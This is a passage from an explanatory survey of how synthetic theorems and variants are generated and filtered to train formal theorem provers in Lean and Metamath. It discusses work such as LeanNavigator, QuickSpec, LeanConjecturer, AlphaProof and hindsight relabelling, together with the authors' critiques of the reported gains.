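Some variants only complicate the seed. One replaces a hypothesis P with "P ↔ True". Another replaces the conclusion A = B with the claim that A belongs to the list whose only element is B. A third replaces the hypothesis that two sets have the same size with the condition that the permutation swapping the two sizes is the identity. Lean accepts all of these, and Wu, Lu and colleagues did not filter out trivial variants.

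### Theorems inside finished proofs

Finished proofs contain smaller theorems. At each point in a Lean proof, the hypotheses and the current goal form a statement that the rest of the proof proves. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (Yin and Gao, 2025) gives the example abc = b(ac) for real numbers. The first step of the proof swaps a and b on the left, which leaves the goal bac = b(ac). This goal is itself a theorem, and the second step, associativity, proves it.

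Wang and Deng cite work going back to 2004 that mined human proofs for such intermediate claims. They pooled the pieces of all available training proofs and recombined them. Their generator picks a library theorem, finds pieces in the pool whose conclusions match the theorem's hypotheses, and joins them as in the example with x³ > 0. They worked in Metamath, a formal language whose only inference rule is substitution. One version of the generator chooses at random, while another uses neural networks trained on the steps of human proofs to make its choices, so that the output is closer to what people derive. Each version produced 10 million new theorems from 21,786 training theorems.

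Extraction alone would yield fewer than 400,000 goals from Mathlib, which Yin and Gao put at around 100,000 theorems with an average of 3.8 tactics each. To get more, their program, LeanNavigator, also explores steps that no human proof took. For each goal, it looks up the 100 best-matching tactic patterns, fills in variable names, and tries up to 200 of the resulting tactics. It then does the same for every new goal. A tactic can turn a true goal into a false one, so the program keeps a goal only if it has found a path of at most eight tactics from that goal to a finished proof. The shortest such path becomes the new theorem's proof. Running 24 processes in parallel for 28 days produced 4.7 million theorems. *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a method that also generates intermediate goals and proof steps in Lean without needing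 known proofs.

### Inequalities built from axioms

A generator can also start from almost nothing. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *INT*, began with a trivial equation such as a = a and applied the axioms of arithmetic and order in a chosen sequence. Their worked example has four steps:

1. Associativity gives a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c.
2. Commutativity turns this into a + (b + c) = (b + a) + c.
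3. Equal numbers are also ≥ each other, so a + (b + c) ≥ (b + a) + c.
4. Adding d on the left and e on the right gives a + (b + c) + d ≥ b + a + c + e, with the new hypothesis d ≥ e.

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) built a similar generator for Lean that starts from well-known inequalities, such as the one between arithmetic and geometric means. One setting, N_S, controls the complexity of the expressions that the program substitutes into these inequalities. Another, N_D, is the number of times it composes the results, for instance by adding two inequalities. With N_S = 4 and N_D = 0, one output is 2a(a − 68) ≤ (a − 68)² + a², which is 2ab ≤ a² + b² with a − 68 in place of b.

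This generator produced 100 statements for each of 56 combinations of settings. Unlike INT, it doesn't write proofs, so the prover had to find them by expert iteration.

### What training on derived theorems gained

The table gives the number of test theorems that provers proved with and without generated theorems in their training data.

| Generator | Test set | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
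| Wang and Deng, random choices | 2,720 Metamath theorems | 557 | 565 |
| Wang and Deng, learned choices | 2,720 Metamath theorems | 557 | 600 |
| Wu, Lu and colleagues | 1,659 Mathlib theorems | 639 | 717 |
| Wu, Lu and colleagues | 244 miniF2F problems | 83 | 89 |
| Yin and Gao | 117 theorems from a Lean tutorial | 30 | 39 |
| Yin and Gao | 493 miniF2F problems | 99 | 104 |

Yin and Gao's comparison is the weakest evidence. Their "without" column gives results for ReProver, an earlier prover built on a different language model, so the difference may not come from the data. A smaller model they trained on the same data found 25 and 52 proofs on the two tests, fewer than ReProver on both.

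The gain of 78 Mathlib theorems should also be interpreted with caution. Each theorem in that test set has a proof that uses at least one library theorem absent from every proof in the standard training set. But the generated proofs use a great many library theorems, probably including some of these, so the model may already have seen them used. Such exposure is a real benefit to a prover, though it makes the test easier than intended. On a random selection of Mathlib theorems, the solve rate rose only from 58.2% to 59.8%.

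All of these gains are small for the amount of data. When Wang and Deng gave the prover only a tenth of the human proofs, 2,179 in all, it proved 454 test theorems. Adding a million generated theorems raised this to 472, and doubling the number of human proofs instead raised it to 476. The million generated theorems therefore helped about as much as another 2,179 human proofs. Wu, Lu and colleagues also found that more data from a single tactic soon stopped helping. They had about 3 million proof steps available per tactic, but fine-tuned on only about 30,000, one for each library theorem used.

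Adding a small share of synthetic theorems can still help. Wu, Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-f, an early language-model prover, completed 2.3% more proofs in Metamath when its developers used INT's method to generate 1% of its training theorems.

### Long derivations with short proofs

Part of the explanation is that the length of a derivation is a poor guide to difficulty. A derivation of n steps shows that a proof of about that length exists, but there may be a much shorter one. The INT example took four steps to derive, yet Lean's `linarith` proves it in one. (INT's own small proof assistant has only the axioms, so the problem is harder there.)

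Yin and Gao's longer example starts from the rule (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ for groups and arrives at

(ab)⁻¹ = (ab)⁻¹(ab)(b⁻¹a⁻¹).

The printed proof has 11 steps, and the third undoes the second. Mathlib's `group` tactic, which proves identities that hold in every group, needs one step. The variants in *Alchemy* each differ by a single change from a theorem already in the library, so a prover that recognizes the original theorem has very little left to prove. Wu, Lu and colleagues wanted to run the method again on its own output, but the enlarged library was too big for their tools.

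Wu, Jiang and colleagues noticed that applying axioms at random often gives theorems with short proofs. They therefore wrote rules for each axiom that choose its arguments, and add hypotheses where needed, so that each step builds on the last. *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) uses a simpler rule in its generator for first-order logic, requiring every inference after the first to use the statement derived just before it. Both methods produce deeper derivations, but a theorem may still have a proof shorter than its derivation.

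Derived theorems also tend not to resemble problems a person would pose. One of Polu and colleagues' inequalities with N_D = 4 has six positive variables, two of which appear only in the hypotheses, and includes the logarithm of 59 + f and a 99th power. The proofs of derived theorems can also differ from those of benchmark problems. Wu, Lu and colleagues found that their models' proofs of 100 miniF2F problems averaged 1.38 steps, mostly with powerful tactics such as `norm_num` and `linarith`. Their variants mainly give practice with `rw` and `apply`, which may be why the gain on miniF2F was smaller.

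The first two rows of the table best show how much resemblance to human mathematics matters, because the number of generated theorems is the same in both. Random choices added 8 proofs and learned choices added 43.

The variety of the training problems also matters. When Wu, Jiang and colleagues trained a transformer on problems from 100 different sequences of axioms, it solved 93.2% of problems from those sequences but only 10.0% of problems from new ones. When they trained it on 5,000 sequences instead, it solved 91.8% of problems from new sequences.

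### Theory exploration

Theory exploration is an older approach that removes trivial statements as it goes. It takes a few functions, such as addition and multiplication, and looks for laws they obey. These candidate laws come without proofs, so the method needs a prover afterwards.

*Theory Exploration* (Einarsdóttir, 2025) describes RoughSpec, a program that finds laws by filling in templates. The template for commutativity is F(x, y) = F(y, x), where F can be any function of two arguments. The program inserts each known function and evaluates both sides on random inputs. Addition passes, but subtraction fails when x and y differ. Given addition and multiplication on the natural numbers, RoughSpec listed 12 laws in under half a second, including commutativity, associativity and distributivity.

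QuickSpec, an earlier program that uses no templates, generates all expressions up to a certain size and groups those that have the same value on every test. *Hipster* (2014) illustrates this with lists, where ++ joins two lists. Suppose the first test uses the random values xs = [], ys = [a] and zs = [b]. The expressions (xs ++ ys) ++ zs and xs ++ (ys ++ zs) both give [a, b], but so does ys ++ zs, because xs is empty. A second test with xs = [c] separates ys ++ zs from the other two. If the other two still agree after several hundred tests, QuickSpec conjectures that they are always equal.

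Pruning removes the trivial laws. Johansson and Smallbone (2021), in *Conjectures, Tests and Proofs*, explain that QuickSpec starts with small expressions and ignores any that it can simplify using an equation it has already found. Once it has found xs ++ [] = xs, it never considers (xs ++ []) ++ ys, so it never reports (xs ++ []) ++ ys = xs ++ ys. A forward generator would count that equation as a new theorem with a valid proof. According to *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (2021), TheSy, a later tool that also filters out redundant laws by rewriting, typically found fewer but more powerful laws than other tools.

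A test for redundancy, like a test for copies, has to be weak, or it would reject every theorem. Simplifying with known equations is a sensible compromise, although the result depends on the order in which equations are discovered. For example, RoughSpec's list contains both 0 + x = x and x + 0 = x because the program had not yet found commutativity, by which either follows from the other.

The main limitation is that these programs usually find only short laws, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, as *Using Counterexample Generation and Theory Exploration to Suggest Missing Hypotheses* (2023) points out. Short laws suit the programs' usual purpose of supplying lemmas for other proofs. Einarsdóttir and colleagues combined QuickSpec with the automated prover Vampire and found more proofs on benchmarks of induction problems than any earlier method. Short laws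 would probably be too easy as training problems for a current prover, but the same pruning could be applied to the output of a forward generator.

### Controlling the difficulty

Another approach is to accept that many derived theorems are too easy or too hard and to control which ones the prover sees. Polu and colleagues tested this early on with inequalities. The prover started with proofs of 100 easy statements, written for the purpose, and had to find the rest itself. Expert iteration eventually proved 6 of the 800 statements with N_D = 6, the hardest setting, while sampling without training between rounds proved none. Solving the easier inequalities evidently helped with the harder ones.

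It is less clear how much the inequalities helped elsewhere. On miniF2F, pass@1 was 27.2% after training on Mathlib alone and 29.6% after training that also included the inequalities and 327 hand-formalized exercises. The exercises may account for much of that difference.

Forward generation has worked best in geometry. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, draws a random figure point by point, and a deduction engine derives every fact it can. The program picks one fact as the goal and traces back what its proof needed. Often the proof uses auxiliary points, which don't appear in the goal or its hypotheses. The program leaves these points out of the problem, so the prover has to construct them itself. This largely solves the problem of short proofs, because the engine can't repeat its derivation without the missing points.

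Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, added a difficulty control. They measure difficulty by the number of steps in the engine's proof, which for olympiad problems correlates with difficulty for people. After each round of training, they adjust the target number of steps to suit the current prover, aiming to maximize the average distance between an attempt's reward and the mean reward. If a share p of attempts succeeds, this distance is 2p(1 − p), twice the value calculated earlier, so it too is greatest when half of the attempts succeed.

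The prover, InternGeometry, is a language model with 32 billion parameters. It first trained on about 7,000 formalized problems with solutions and then on about 6,000 synthetic problems. The table shows how it did on 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Formalized problems only | 22 |
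| Plus easy synthetic problems | 29 |
| Plus hard synthetic problems | 24 |
| Plus synthetic problems of all levels, in random order | 38 |
| Plus the same problems with rising difficulty | 44 |

The hard problems alone were nearly useless, because the prover almost never earned a reward. The last two rows use the same problems in a different order, so the order explains the six extra solutions, although some of the difference could be chance because each row reports a single training run.

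AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems after training on about 300 million examples. Zhao and colleagues stress that they used only 13,000 examples, but their prover began as a general language model that had already learned a lot of mathematics.

Geometry is unusually well suited to this method because a special-purpose engine can work out nearly all the consequences of a figure. Wu, Lu and colleagues considered building statements from scratch the same way in Lean, but judged that it would be hard to implement and would take a lot of domain knowledge and engineering.

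## Asking a language model for variants of a known problem

Given a theorem from Mathlib, a language model can write dozens of similar statements in seconds. Most look like something a mathematician might ask, which is rarely true of theorems derived by rule. But the model's statements come without proofs, so some are false. Many also repeat what the library already contains.

The simplest systems use a ready-made model with a fixed prompt. The model doesn't learn from the prover's results, so developers can fit the problems to the prover only by changing what goes into the prompt or by filtering the model's output.

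### One inequality and seven variants

The table shows the usual kinds of change applied to the seed statement that a/b + b/a ≥ 2 for all positive real numbers a and b.

| Kind of change | Variant | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Special case | a + 1/a ≥ 2 for a > 0 | yes |
| Generalization | a/b + b/c + c/a ≥ 3 for a, b, c > 0 | yes |
| Weaker hypothesis | a/b + b/a ≥ 2 whenever ab > 0 | yes |
| Still weaker hypothesis | a/b + b/a ≥ 2 whenever a and b are not 0 | no |
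| Stronger hypothesis | a/b + b/a ≥ 5/2 whenever a ≥ 2b > 0 | yes |
| Analogue | eˣ + e⁻ˣ ≥ 2 for every real x | yes |
| Step towards the proof | 2ab ≤ a² + b² | yes |

The special case sets b = 1. Setting c = b in the generalization gives a/b + 1 + b/a ≥ 3, which is the seed with 1 added to both sides. If the variant with a stronger hypothesis kept the old conclusion, it would follow immediately from the seed, so it also raises the bound from 2 to 5/2. The last variant is the earlier theorem `two_mul_le`, and dividing both sides by ab gives the seed.

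The false variant fails at a = 1 and b = −1, where the left side is −2. The mistake is easy to make because a statement with fewer hypotheses looks simpler but is stronger. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) even gives removing a condition as an example of simplifying a problem.

Which variants are useful depends on whether the prover can already prove the seed. A prover that never proves it may still be able to prove a special case or a step towards the proof. A generalization is a better exercise if the prover always succeeds on the seed. One way to cover both situations is to ask for every kind of variant. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a model write one variant of each seed in each of five categories: simplification, generalization, lemma, proof step and reformulation.

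### What survives the filters

A prompt can also let the model choose what kind of change to make. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a whole Mathlib file and asked for theorems similar but not identical to those in it, "as many as possible". Starting from a file with a single theorem, the system produced 412 conjectures with that phrase in the prompt, but stopped after one malformed conjecture without it.

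The model was asked to write only the statements. A program copied the variable declarations and other context from the seed file, because models often import libraries or cite lemmas that don't exist when they also write the surrounding Lean code.

Each conjecture then went through three tests. Lean first checked that it was well-formed. The command `exact?` then searched Mathlib and the earlier conjectures for a single statement that proves it directly, and the conjecture counted as new only if the search found none. Finally, the conjecture counted as trivial if the tactic `aesop` could prove it. The well-formed, new conjectures became the input for the next round, for up to 15 rounds per file.

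In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar pipeline for physics. They took 2,933 lemmas from PhysLean, a Lean library of physics, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for ten conjectures based on each. For every well-formed conjecture, they sampled 16 proofs from three provers and kept the conjecture if Lean accepted at least one. The table gives the number of statements left after each stage.

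| Stage | LeanConjecturer | PhysProver |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 12,289 | 29,330 |
| Well-formed | 10,950 | 6,971 |
| New according to `exact?` | 4,130 | not required |
| Not proved by `aesop` | 3,776 | not required |
| Proved by a prover | not required | 2,608 |

About 89% of o3's conjectures were well-formed, but only 24% of those about physics were, where a statement may depend on many specialized definitions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than Claude on the physics lemmas. The novelty test removed most of LeanConjecturer's statements (6,820), while `aesop` removed only 354 more. So o3 wrote correct Lean, but mostly repeated known facts or its own earlier conjectures.

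The two pipelines also allow different kinds of flawed statements. LeanConjecturer doesn't test whether statements are true, so its 3,776 statements include false ones. Its novelty test may also discard true statements, because the command `exact?` can use earlier conjectures that have no proof yet and would reject a true statement that is a special case of a false one. PhysProver's 2,608 statements are all true, but nothing in the pipeline removes trivial ones or copies of library lemmas.

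Theorems with unnecessary hypotheses also get through. Onda and colleagues print one stating that if a set is alpha-open, meaning that it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior, then its interior is also alpha-open. The hypothesis is unnecessary because the interior of any set is open, and every open set is alpha-open.

Later projects built on these pipelines. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses the same two commands, `exact?` and `aesop`, in a system that judges whether a theorem is new. *MathlibLemma* (2026) also prompts a model with Mathlib files, and adds a final stage that writes and repairs proofs of the resulting lemmas.

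### What provers gained from the conjectures

Onda and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B by reinforcement learning on 192 of their conjectures, all about interiors and closures in topology. They measured progress by having the model attempt each statement 128 times. After ten passes through the data, they added 121 conjectures about a related kind of set and trained for another 24 passes.

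| Training | Accepted proofs, out of 24,576 | Statements solved, out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,285 | 47 |
| 10 passes | 3,657 | 49 |
| 34 passes | 5,307 | 50 |

Training more than doubled the number of accepted proofs, but the prover solved only three more statements. Most of the gain came from proving the same statements more often, as the average pass rate on statements it could solve rose from 38% to 83%. The other 142 statements, some of them false, still gave no reward.

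The statements in this table are also the ones the prover trained on. It solved nine of 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets, which were not in the training data, both before and after training. Its accepted proofs rose from 466 to 536 out of 1,792 attempts, so the improvement hardly transferred even to a closely related topic.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same prover on their 2,608 conjectures and the 2,933 original lemmas. On 250 held-out physics lemmas, pass@16 rose from 34.0% to 36.4%, which means the prover proved six more lemmas. On miniF2F it solved 170 of 244 problems instead of 167. Differences this small could be partly due to chance. The main experiments also didn't include a run without the conjectures, so it's unclear whether the conjectures added anything to the effect of the human-written lemmas.

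Another experiment suggests that the source of the proofs matters. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the prover on proofs by people and other provers, its pass@16 fell to 27.6%. Fine-tuning it instead on its own accepted proofs raised pass@16 to 35.6%.

### Feeding proved theorems back into the prompt

A model can build on earlier results without further training if its prompt includes them. Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) use this approach in the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, described in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*. The loop starts with a short file of definitions, and o3 writes conjectures about them. Lean removes the malformed and known ones, then o3 makes up to 16 attempts to prove each of the others, using Lean's error messages as feedback. The loop adds each proved theorem and its proof to the file, and the whole file goes into the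 prompt for later conjectures and proofs.

The paper compares this with a simpler loop, in which o3 writes a statement and its proof together. Let s(T) be the probability that the model states theorem T, and r(T) the probability that one attempt to prove T succeeds. The simple loop finds T with a probability proportional to s(T)r(T). With N attempts at each statement, the probability is instead proportional to

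s(T)(1 − (1 − r(T))^N).

Suppose the model states two theorems equally often, and its chance of proving them in one attempt is 0.5 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The simple loop then finds the first theorem 25 times as often as the second. With N = 16, the factors in brackets are almost 1 and about 0.28, so the ratio falls to 3.6. Hard theorems therefore make up a larger share of the output. The total output is smaller, because the loop spends many attempts on statements it never proves. (The formula assumes independent attempts, which is only roughly right when each attempt responds to the last error.)

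Kasaura and colleagues chose three kinds of set absent from Mathlib, including alpha-open sets, and called them P1, P2 and P3 so that o3 couldn't draw on anything it had read about them. The target was the published theorem that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. Each method had 20 runs of 14 million tokens. The simple loop found an average of 328 theorems per run but never the target. The Conjecturing-Proving Loop averaged 106 per run and reached the target in five of its 20 runs. The reported p-value of 0.024 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.047, so the evidence is fairly weak.

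The growing file seems to help with proofs too. When o3 tried to prove the loop's 2,123 theorems again, it succeeded on 99% with the file as context and on 91% with only the definitions. This comparison is somewhat biased, because the set includes only theorems that o3 had already proved with such a file in the prompt. The target theorem is better evidence, because o3 couldn't prove it even in ordinary language with only the definitions, but could with a generated file as context.

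### Rewriting by symmetry and difficulty

Provers often fail on a problem after a change that a person would hardly notice. The benchmark Ineq-Comp tests this by making small changes to olympiad-level inequalities, such as adding together two copies with different variables, which would turn a/b + b/a ≥ 2 into a/b + b/a + c/d + d/c ≥ 4. *EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a prover on rewritten problems to make it more robust.

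Two kinds of prompt and one program generated the variants. The first prompt asks for a harder or easier version of a theorem, for example by changing its constraints or its level of abstraction. The second asks for the theorem's logical structure and then for versions in three to five other fields. The program produces equivalent statements by reordering the hypotheses or applying rules such as commutativity. Many of its outputs are copies that a duplicate filter should remove.

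The prompts turned 70,000 seeds into 57,400 statements that passed Lean's syntax check and a model judge. The program expanded these to 96,700. Two strong provers then sampled 50 proofs per statement, yielding accepted proofs for 39,200 distinct statements. The table gives pass@32 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training data | FormalMATH subset | miniF2F | Ineq-Comp, original problems | Ineq-Comp, changed problems |
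|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 44.7% | 52.1% | 43.3% | 14.9% |
| Plus prompted variants | 52.0% | 68.2% | 50.4% | 33.1% |
| Plus equivalent copies | 54.0% | 69.8% | 52.2% | 34.0% |

The rate on the changed inequalities more than doubled, which was the result Tian and colleagues wanted. The equivalent copies added only one or two points on each test.

However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new statements from the effect of their proofs. The proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 671B and Goedel-Prover-V2 8B, both much stronger than the model being trained, so some of the gain may come from imitating better provers. Training the same model on those provers' proofs of the original 70,000 seeds could test this.

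Tian and colleagues also compared rewriting a problem's Lean code directly with rewriting the problem in ordinary language and then translating it into Lean. From 400 seed problems, direct rewriting produced more usable statements. Zhang and colleagues found the same in physics, where automatic translators couldn't handle the many dependencies between definitions.

### Keeping variants near the prover's level

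According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), when a problem is too hard for ByteDance's prover to solve in a single pass, a model writes easier variants of it for the training set. Reinforcement learning excludes problems with a proof rate above 1/4 because they are too easy.

The limit of 1/4 is strict because it drops problems with pass rates near 1/2, whose rewards vary most. A strict limit makes more sense if a rare proof of a hard problem teaches more than a common one, or if pass rates rise quickly once training begins. Tian and colleagues kept the 2,718 problems that their model solved sometimes but less than half the time. Leang and colleagues kept a problem if between one and five of eight attempts succeeded.

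Leang and colleagues used their five kinds of variant in a later stage of training without any such limit. To save compute, they had their prover write only one proof per variant and trained on the proofs without checking them in Lean. They kept every proof that referred to the right statement. When they later checked a random 2,000 of these proofs, Lean accepted 87.8%.

That leaves about one example in eight with an invalid proof. The high acceptance rate is arguably the bigger problem, because it means most of the variants were easy. The average pass rate is 87.8%, so at least three quarters of the variants must have a pass rate of one half or more, and Dong and Ma discard proofs at that level as trivial.

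### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

A developer with enough compute can start from a huge pool of statements and let the training system choose among them. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics and a tree search to explore where they lead. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the statements came from around one million problems in ordinary language, which a fine-tuned Gemini model translated into Lean. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 80 million formal statements.

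That is about 80 statements per problem, so the translator must also have been generating variants. As Chen and Jiang point out, a bad translation is still a statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement in half of its attempts, and it can earn a reward and learn from either a proof or a disproof.

In AlphaProof, a component called the matchmaker selects which statements the prover attempts next. The supplement to the paper by Hubert and colleagues gives the matchmaker's weights for the main training run.

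| Status of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 1.0 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

"Undecided" presumably means that the prover has found neither a proof nor a disproof, and "interesting" presumably means that it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. This reading fits Chen and Jiang's account, in which both kinds of problem have priority.

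Suppose, for example, that 5 million of the 80 million statements are interesting, 40 million undecided, 25 million fully proved and 10 million disproved, and that the matchmaker picks statements in proportion to their weights. The interesting statements are then only 6% of the pool but get 55% of the attempts. The undecided ones get 44% and the fully proved ones 0.3%. So the prover still occasionally repeats problems it has mastered, whereas a fixed cut-off would exclude them altogether.

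The matchmaker also adjusts the number of search simulations per attempt. The first attempt at a statement gets 250, and each failure multiplies that number by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000. A statement reaches the limit after 27 failures.

### Training on variants of a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls this Test-Time RL. A language model writes millions of variants, and a copy of the trained prover practises on them and on the target problem until it finds a proof.

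Chen and Jiang list simplified, generalized and analogous versions of the target, as well as small automatic changes to its assumptions. Rute (2024), in the Lean community's chat, passes on examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: the same statement restricted to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound. These special cases are true whenever the claim about all numbers is true, and many are probably easier.

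Several settings differ from the main run. The search budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure, so it grows much faster than in the main run. Earlier material from Mathlib and the main run makes up a quarter of the training data instead of a tenth, perhaps to keep the prover from forgetting general skills as it specializes.

AlphaProof used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. It took up to three days per problem and failed to solve the other two, both in combinatorics.

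Seed-Prover also generates statements while working on a single problem, but uses them as lemmas instead of training on them. Its proposer suggests properties that might hold, for example that an unknown function is injective or periodic. In the setting that uses the most compute, it starts with about 5,000 such conjectures. The prover tries to prove or disprove each one, and can then use the best of those it proves in the main proof. The lemmas with low proof rates were often the crucial ones.

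Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's solve rates by subject for four compute budgets per problem, measured in TPU-hours. A TPU-hour is one hour on one TPU, an AI chip made by Google.

| Subject | Search only, 2 TPU-minutes | Search only, 12 TPU-hours | Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | Training on variants, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
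| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Solve rates are higher with training on variants in every subject except Putnam geometry. The 39.5% for search in that row may be a misprint, since it equals the figure for Putnam number theory and is far above the 4.3% beside it. About four in five IMO combinatorics problems remain unsolved even after 500 TPU-days.

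These numbers don't show how much of the improvement came from the variants. The largest budget with variants, 500 TPU-days, is 12,000 TPU-hours, a thousand times the largest budget for search alone. Even 50 TPU-days is a hundred times the largest search budget. A longer search with the same compute might have produced some of the improvement.

The first two columns give a rough estimate of what longer searches would achieve. Between them, compute grows by a factor of 360 and the solve rate for IMO number theory rises by 22.7 points, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, search alone with 500 TPU-days would solve 88% of the number theory problems, more than the 75.7% that AlphaProof solved by training on variants. The same calculation gives 63% for algebra and 16% for combinatorics, both lower than the actual results with variants. Extrapolating from two points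 is very uncertain, and gains usually shrink as solve rates rise, so this isn't evidence that the variants did harm in number theory, but they may not have helped there either.

A search with 500 TPU-days and no further training would show how much of the gain is due to compute. Training on unrelated problems with the same compute would show whether it matters that the practice problems are variants of the target.

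## Turning failed proofs into smaller problems

A proof that Lean rejects earns no reward, but parts of it may still be useful. Each intermediate claim, or subgoal, is a formal statement that can serve as a separate problem, and it concerns the same objects as a theorem somebody wants proved. Training on subgoals gives the prover practice at the steps where it got stuck.

### Two subgoals from one failed attempt

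Suppose the target problem is to show that, for positive real numbers a, b and c,

a²/b + b²/c + c²/a ≥ a + b + c,

and a weak prover writes this:

```lean
theorem target (a b c : ℝ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
    a ^ 2 / b + b ^ 2 / c + c ^ 2 / a ≥ a + b + c := by
  have h₁ : a ^ 2 / b ≥ 2 * a - b := by linarith
  have h₂ : a ^ 2 / b ≥ a := by linarith
  linarith
```

The keyword `have` states a subgoal, and the tactic after `by` should prove it. Here `linarith` fails all three times because it handles only linear arithmetic.

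The subgoal `h₁` is true. Since (a − b)² ≥ 0, we have a² ≥ 2ab − b², and dividing by b gives `h₁`. The whole problem follows from it, because the same inequality holds for the other two fractions and the three right-hand sides add up to (2a − b) + (2b − c) + (2c − a) = a + b + c.

The subgoal `h₂` is false, since a = 1 and b = 2 would give 1/2 ≥ 1. The mistake is tempting because three inequalities of this form would also add up to the target.

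Lean's tactic `extract_goal` prints the goal at any point of a proof as a separate theorem. Here are `h₁` as a new problem and the negation of `h₂`, both with proofs:

```lean
theorem subgoal (a b : ℝ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) :
    a ^ 2 / b ≥ 2 * a - b := by
  rw [ge_iff_le, le_div_iff₀ hb]
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]

theorem subgoal_neg :
    ¬ ∀ (a b : ℝ), a > 0 → b > 0 → a ^ 2 / b ≥ a := by
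  intro h
  have := h 1 2 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at this
```

In `subgoal`, the `rw` line multiplies both sides by b. A negation test that finds the second proof would remove `h₂` from the training set. The hypothesis a > 0 in `subgoal` is unnecessary. Unnecessary hypotheses are common because extraction copies hypotheses from the parent theorem whether or not the subgoal needs them.

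### Hindsight relabelling

In goal-based reinforcement learning, one way to learn from a failed attempt is to relabel it as a success at a different task. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong spot, the attempt is still an example of how to push a block to that spot.

Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021), in *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay*, applied this to a simple prover for first-order logic. The prover works by refutation, which means that it assumes the conjecture is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Their example has three premises:

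1. If X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.
2. Alice is a parent of Bob.
3. Bob is a parent of Charlie.

To prove that Alice is somebody's grandparent, the prover assumes that she is nobody's grandparent. It uses premise 1 to derive that no child of Alice has a child. It then uses premise 2 to derive that Bob has no child, which contradicts premise 3.

Suppose the search runs out of time just after it derives that Bob has no child. A system that learns only from finished proofs learns nothing from this attempt. Hindsight relabelling treats "Bob has no child" as if it had been the goal. The statements that led to it become positive examples, and the other statements from the search become negative ones. A neural network learns from these examples to estimate whether a statement helps to reach a given goal, and the prover uses the estimates to decide what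 to work on next.

One search can produce thousands of statements. Each can serve as a goal, which gives far more examples than the network can use. The system therefore samples them and picks short goals more often, because the real goal, a contradiction, is the shortest possible statement.

Aygün and colleagues trained provers for seven days, with and without relabelling, on 1,116 conjectures from TPTP, a standard problem library. The conjectures cover 20 domains, each with its own axioms. The table shows how many conjectures the provers proved in some of these domains.

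| Domain | Conjectures | No learning | Learning from proofs only | With relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory (FLD1) | 135 | 9 | 12 | 66 |
| Field theory (FLD2) | 143 | 6 | 8 | 86 |
| Medicine (MED1) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Logic (LCL4) | 168 | 35 | 120 | 155 |
| Geometry (GEO6) | 164 | 86 | 164 | 164 |
| All 20 domains | 1,116 | 490 | 753 | 949 |

Relabelling helped most where successes were rarest. Of the 196 additional conjectures proved with relabelling, 132 came from the two field theory domains, where the prover without learning had proved only 15 of 278. In geometry, where it could already prove half of the conjectures, learning from proofs alone was enough. For comparison, E, a leading hand-engineered prover, proved 972 conjectures with up to seven days per problem.

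This is the clearest ablation of mined problems. Both versions had the same time and conjectures, but only one learned from failed searches. However, the counts are cumulative solve rates on the training problems, and the network only ranks statements for a conventional search. A language model that writes whole proofs might benefit less.

The mined goals also have an advantage over theorems derived by rule, because they at least come from attempts to prove a target conjecture. The same group had earlier trained a prover on theorems generated from the axioms of each domain, and Aygün and colleagues write that such theorems can be very different from the target conjectures.

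### Writing an outline with gaps

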